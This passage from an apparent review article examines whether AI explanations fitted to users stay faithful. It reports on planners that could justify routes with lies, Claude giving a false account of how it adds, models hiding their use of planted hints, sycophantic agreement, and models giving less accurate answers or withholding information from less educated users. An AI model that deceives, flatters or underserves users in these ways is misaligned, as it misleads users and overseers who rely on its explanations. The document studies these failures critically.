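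These results don't contradict those of Mindlin and colleagues as directly as they seem to. Mindlin and colleagues gave people credit for predicting the model's answer, right or wrong, whereas the study by He and colleagues gave credit only for the right decision. A user who learned to reason exactly like the model would score perfectly in the income experiment but would repeat all the AI's mistakes about loans. To recognise those mistakes, people would need to know something about the model's limits or have good reasons of their own to disagree.

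The time users spent doesn't fully explain the differences either. Extra time may have helped users of SNAPE-PM and Explanation Navigator, but the GPT-4 group spent almost twice as long as the dashboard group and didn't make better decisions.

### Telling an adviser what the listener knows

The clearest evidence that adaptation helps comes from human advisers. In *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004) paired 60 advanced computer science students, who acted as a helpdesk, with 60 psychology and humanities students, who acted as clients. The clients sent six prepared questions in writing, such as why a printer prints only one part of a web page, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

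Before the conversation, Wittwer and colleagues tested how much each client knew about computers. One group of advisers saw the client's results as four ratings, for computers in general, the internet, and two technical terms relevant to the current question. A second group saw somebody else's ratings, and a third saw none. Clients explained the answers to the six questions in their own words before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3.

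| Information given to the adviser | Average gain in the client's score | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| None | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Someone else's | 0.80 | 4.70 |

Advisers must have used the details of the client's ratings, because somebody else's ratings didn't work as well as the client's own. If the ratings had only reminded advisers that they were writing for a beginner, either set should have worked equally well. Advisers tended to write longer answers for clients with lower ratings, but the correlation was weak (−0.32), so they probably adapted in other ways as well.

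The difference between wrong information and none was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers later tested wrong information more systematically, in work that became part of Wittwer's doctoral thesis, *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005). In an experiment with 45 pairs, some advisers got ratings that overstated the client's knowledge, and others got ratings that understated it. Clients learned less in both cases. Those whose advisers overestimated them asked more questions about things they hadn't understood, while those whose advisers underestimated them mostly asked for information the answer had left out. A system could use this difference to work out whether its user model overestimates or underestimates the user.

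Moore and Paris argue that feedback can make up for a poor user model. In the first helpdesk experiment, clients whose advisers had no information or the wrong information asked about twice as many questions but still learned less. Feedback therefore didn't fully compensate for a poor initial user model, at least in written conversations where neither side could see or hear the other. However, the clients were asking prepared questions, and people with a real computer problem might have persisted longer.

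Four ratings are also far less detailed than the user models that Sparck Jones considered unrealistic, and a chatbot could ask for the ratings in under a minute. In an earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz, clients rated themselves, and those whose advisers saw the ratings still learned more and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the others.

### When the system does the adapting

There is much less evidence that machines can adapt as usefully as these advisers. People did not learn significantly more from SNAPE-PM when it modelled their traits as well as their knowledge, and Buçinca and colleagues found only a modest gain from predicting the user's foil. Axelsson and Skantze (2019) built a system that adapted its presentation of art in a gallery to the listener. Mindlin and colleagues cite that work as evidence that adaptive explanations don't consistently lead to better understanding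 than fixed ones.

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia reported a very large effect with a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which are puzzles whose values must obey a set of rules. The program gives students hints, and up to six pages explain why and how it chose each one. In 2021, the group found that students who disliked mental effort paid less attention to these pages, and that less conscientious students learned more when they had them. Students with both traits might therefore benefit from explanations they would normally ignore.

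In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) recruited only students with both traits. For 20 of them, the first page opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed it within 27 seconds. Another 16 had to click a button to see the same pages. The system therefore adapted to what students were likely to ignore, rather than to what they knew.

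Students in the personalised group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. They achieved 70% of the improvement possible between the first test and the last, compared with 20%. The difference between the groups was 2.88 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for the effect of opening a page automatically. It is hard to see how reading so briefly about why hints were chosen could teach students so much about the algorithm. The two students in the other group who spent longest on the later pages learned very little.

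The experiment also doesn't show that students need different treatment. Bahel and colleagues gave the automatic pages only to students with the two traits, so the same change might have helped everyone. To test the personalisation, they would also have to check whether conscientious students who enjoy mental effort did better with the button than with the automatic pages.

The students' opinions of the explanations did not match how much they learned. Those who got the automatic pages said they understood better why the program gave hints, but they tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing than the other group did. Although the differences in distraction and confusion were not statistically significant, designers who looked only at ratings of the explanations would have had no reason to choose the version whose users learned more.

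## Does an explanation fitted to the user stay true to the system?

A user can follow an explanation, remember it and still be wrong about the system if the explanation was wrong. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the system's behaviour. Fitting it to the user can make it less faithful, because the system then chooses its words partly for their effect.

The route planner's explanation could depart from its reasoning in three ways. The planner could leave out a true detail, for example by telling driver C that the bridge is closed without correcting C's estimate for the hill road. It could simplify until the statement is false, for example by telling a hurried driver that the hill road is the only one open when the motorway is open but ten minutes slower. Or it could tell drivers what they expect to hear. A driver who guesses that the planner chooses scenic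 roads will probably be satisfied with "It's the prettier drive", even though the planner has no data on scenery.

Every usable explanation leaves something out. The omission does harm when it leads the listener to a false conclusion. Driver C may take the motorway tomorrow because of such a conclusion, but driver A loses nothing by not hearing how the planner stores its map.

### When a false correction would do

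Model reconciliation originally allowed only true corrections to the user's beliefs. False statements can also make a plan look best, and Chakraborti and colleagues noted that a planner not limited to true corrections could deceive people.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* gives the example of a robot in a damaged building. Its supervisor, Dave, asks for a photo of the swimming pool. His blueprint shows a direct route from the engine room, so he asks why the robot plans to go the long way round.

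| The robot's reply | Corrections | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubble blocks two places (the shortest true explanation) | 2 | Yes, but later news can undermine it |
| Rubble blocks two places, chosen so that later news can't undermine the explanation | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |

After the first reply, Dave hears that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't go that way. The robot then has to add that rubble blocks that route too. The second reply would have prevented the confusion without being any longer. Each false reply needs only one correction, but Dave would have no reason to doubt either reply.

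Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a planner can find true explanations more easily than false ones. Suppose the planner's model and the user's each contain 50 facts and differ on ten. The planner then has 2^10 sets of true corrections to search, but it could have as many as 2^100 sets if it were also allowed to say false things. They conclude that a planner would not deceive users unless someone programmed it to, except by omission, because the shortest true explanations already leave some misconceptions in place. This is less reassuring for language models, which can produce a plausible reason without such a search.

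Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, gave 147 participants a similar problem, in which a member of a search-and-rescue team had to explain a route to a teammate. The true explanation meant listing every pile of rubble, while a single lie about a blocked door would satisfy the teammate. One group imagined explaining the route to a human, another judged a robot that did so, and a third imagined explaining it to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate favoured it. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, only those with a robot teammate still supported lying.

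Participants were more comfortable with the explanation that two blocks of the building had no connection in the upper part of the map. This was true, but it was unfaithful to the planning because it had played no part in it. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation.

Survey participants were not asked to imagine being deceived, and they were told that the lie would help the team. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare a planner that tells such lies to a doctor who hides bad news for the patient's good. They report that both doctors and patients now support this practice much less than they once did, and ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor conceals part of the truth.

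### The sum that Claude explained wrongly

MYCIN's explanations came directly from the rules it was using. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an example on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an outdated model, adds 36 and 59.

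The model makes two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel calculations, so the model hadn't switched methods.

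The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped how it adds. Its explanation is the one most users would expect, and it would help a child learning to add, but it doesn't describe what the model did.

This explanation would also do well in a simulation test, because the schoolbook method gives the correct sum and so predicts the model's answer whenever the model is right. Only the model's mistakes could reveal that it uses a different method. An explanation can therefore predict behaviour well and still be wrong about its cause.

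### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

For many users, though, a good prediction is what matters most. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

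gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

Self-explanations contain useful information, but most of it doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. Explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer worked almost as well. With these, the average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5 models. Much of the benefit apparently comes from having any plausible reason for the answer.

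Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

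People may benefit less from explanations than automated predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Two language models given the same kind of task improved by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average.

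One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but doesn't determine the model's next answer. A language model that fits its explanations to the user could worsen this problem, because a familiar comparison may be more convincing without being more informative.

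### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they learned by imitation, training them on accurate descriptions might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the model Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". They removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. In a second task, they replaced some of the model's internal activations and recorded the effect on its output. They then trained models to predict these results.

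| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Removing a hint: fully correct | Replacing activations: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama did. Strictly speaking, the trained version describes the original model rather than itself, because training changed it. Li and colleagues say people should still check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

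Hints are also an unusually simple cause to report. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated mistakes that models made on ordinary requests. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Gemma 3 said that a short program returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

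Training on many such experiments made models better at predicting whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, even for prompts from a new source. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. This is a serious limitation, because a user who doesn't suspect that the names "max" and "min" affect the behaviour won't think to ask about them.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models on how well their explanations help an outsider predict their behaviour. A model might explain that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but an accurate description of it would tell an auditor when to expect needless refusals.

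Researchers disagree about whether models can observe their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. In one common test, researchers alter a model's activations and ask the model whether it noticed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added cases that changed only the prompt. Four models often reported these prompt changes as internal tampering too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying where it came from.

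*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while altering the model's internal states, and found evidence that the alterations caused the model's reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that training can teach small models to locate such alterations. But noticing an alteration is much easier than explaining a decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, accurate self-reports appeared long after the model had become good at the decisions, so a model may do a task well without being able to describe how.

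### Agreeing too readily and expecting too little

When a user states a belief, a language model can use it to predict which answer the user would like. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to agree with users even when this made their answers less accurate. For example, the assistants got more factual questions wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. Training on people's preferences seemed to be part of the cause, because people often preferred answers that matched the user's views.

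The explanation can then hide how the system reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. Li and colleagues' untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, but removing the hint changed the answer in about half. If the hint is the user's own opinion, the user gets that opinion back with reasons that appear independent of it.

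Driver B, who thinks the motorway is faster, could easily get such an answer from a planner that uses a language model to talk to people. But driver B may be right, so the planner should change its answer if the driver reports that the roadworks have finished, but not if the driver only repeats the claim. A developer can test for this by asking the same question while stating the opposite belief. If the recommendation also reverses, the planner is following the driver's opinion instead of the road data.

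A model may also harm users by assuming they can't use a full answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, found that language models answered less accurately when users appeared to have less education or weaker English, with the largest drop when both applied. Users from outside the United States fared much better if they had more formal education. One model, Claude, also withheld information from less educated users more often.

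Simpler wording can't justify giving less educated users less accurate answers, because the correct answer to a factual question is the same for everyone. One possible explanation in the paper is that training on human preferences may inadvertently reward this behaviour. The models date from 2024, so the results don't show how current models behave. Developers can repeat the test on any new model by changing only the description of the user and checking whether the facts in the answer change. Without such tests, a user may never learn that a model's guess about their education affected the answer.

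### A model that teaches people about itself

Despite these risks, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to form a more detailed picture of their users. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes that a model should help someone understand the model itself through a conversation of several turns. It would keep track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and offer help without waiting for a question. The paper contrasts this with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine the model's internal workings.

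One example from Kim and colleagues is a chess program that has discovered a strategy unknown to human players. By talking to a player, it finds that they understand sacrifices but struggle with complex positions. It then sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone and answers their questions. Someone writing a fixed explanation would have to guess where the player needed help. Kim and colleagues also hope that such conversations will help people keep up as models become more capable.

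They admit that this approach gives up some completeness. A conversation follows what the person needs to know, so it may miss an important behaviour that nobody thought to discuss. They therefore consider inspective methods better for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also acknowledge that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour, and suggest that the person and the model could investigate it together by trying new cases.

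A more serious objection is that a model with poor aims could use its picture of the user to mislead them. In ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), Subbarao Kambhampati said of his own research on planners, "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it". A model can use information about which terms a user doesn't understand to predict which errors they are unlikely to notice.

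Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be wrong for a model that deceives successfully. But they argue that a long conversation would make deception harder, because the model would have to keep its story consistent. They also suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal workings while it explains the effects, then compare its account with what they observe. That comparison would be a much better safeguard than a long conversation. Claude's account of addition was consistent, and its answers to further questions about carrying the 1 might well have been consistent too. Kim and colleagues also don't test their proposal with an experiment, so it is unclear how much people would learn from such conversations.

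### Keeping a fitted explanation true

The most direct safeguard is to compute the explanation from the system's workings and use the user model only to select which parts to present. A route planner can do this because it can look up the travel times it compared. If a language model writes the final wording, the planner still has to check that wording.

This is much harder for language models themselves. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn a model's activations into readable descriptions. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether editing a prompt would change the target model's behaviour. Claude did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and two other predictors gave similar results. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly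 stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, so they may be more useful for finding secrets than for explaining everyday mistakes.

A visible user model would help with a different problem, the system's mistaken assumptions about users, because users could correct them. Yida Chen and colleagues, who found representations of user attributes inside Llama 2, built a dashboard that showed the model's guesses about these attributes and let the user change them.

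The route planner could show more specific assumptions, such as "You already know the bridge is closed", and what it left out because of them. The first driver could then correct the mistake and get the missing sentence. Kim and colleagues suggest a written summary at the end of a conversation, which other people could check too. Neither measure would expose a false explanation that the user had no reason to question, and a deceptive system could also display a false user model.

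Testing an explanation's predictions against what the system does can catch some of these errors. If Gemma's explanation for its mistake is the names "max" and "min", a programmer can rename them and run the request again to see whether the mistake remains. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations, which try 5 to 15 such edits, cost about $1 to $2 each. But rare, harmful exceptions can remain even when average results are good, and Mayne and colleagues warn that their own measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

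The cases must therefore include some where an omitted or simplified detail would matter. After telling driver C that the bridge is closed, the planner could ask which road C now expects to be fastest. If C says the motorway, this shows that the planner's true but incomplete answer left a mistake in place, which the planner can correct before C sets off.
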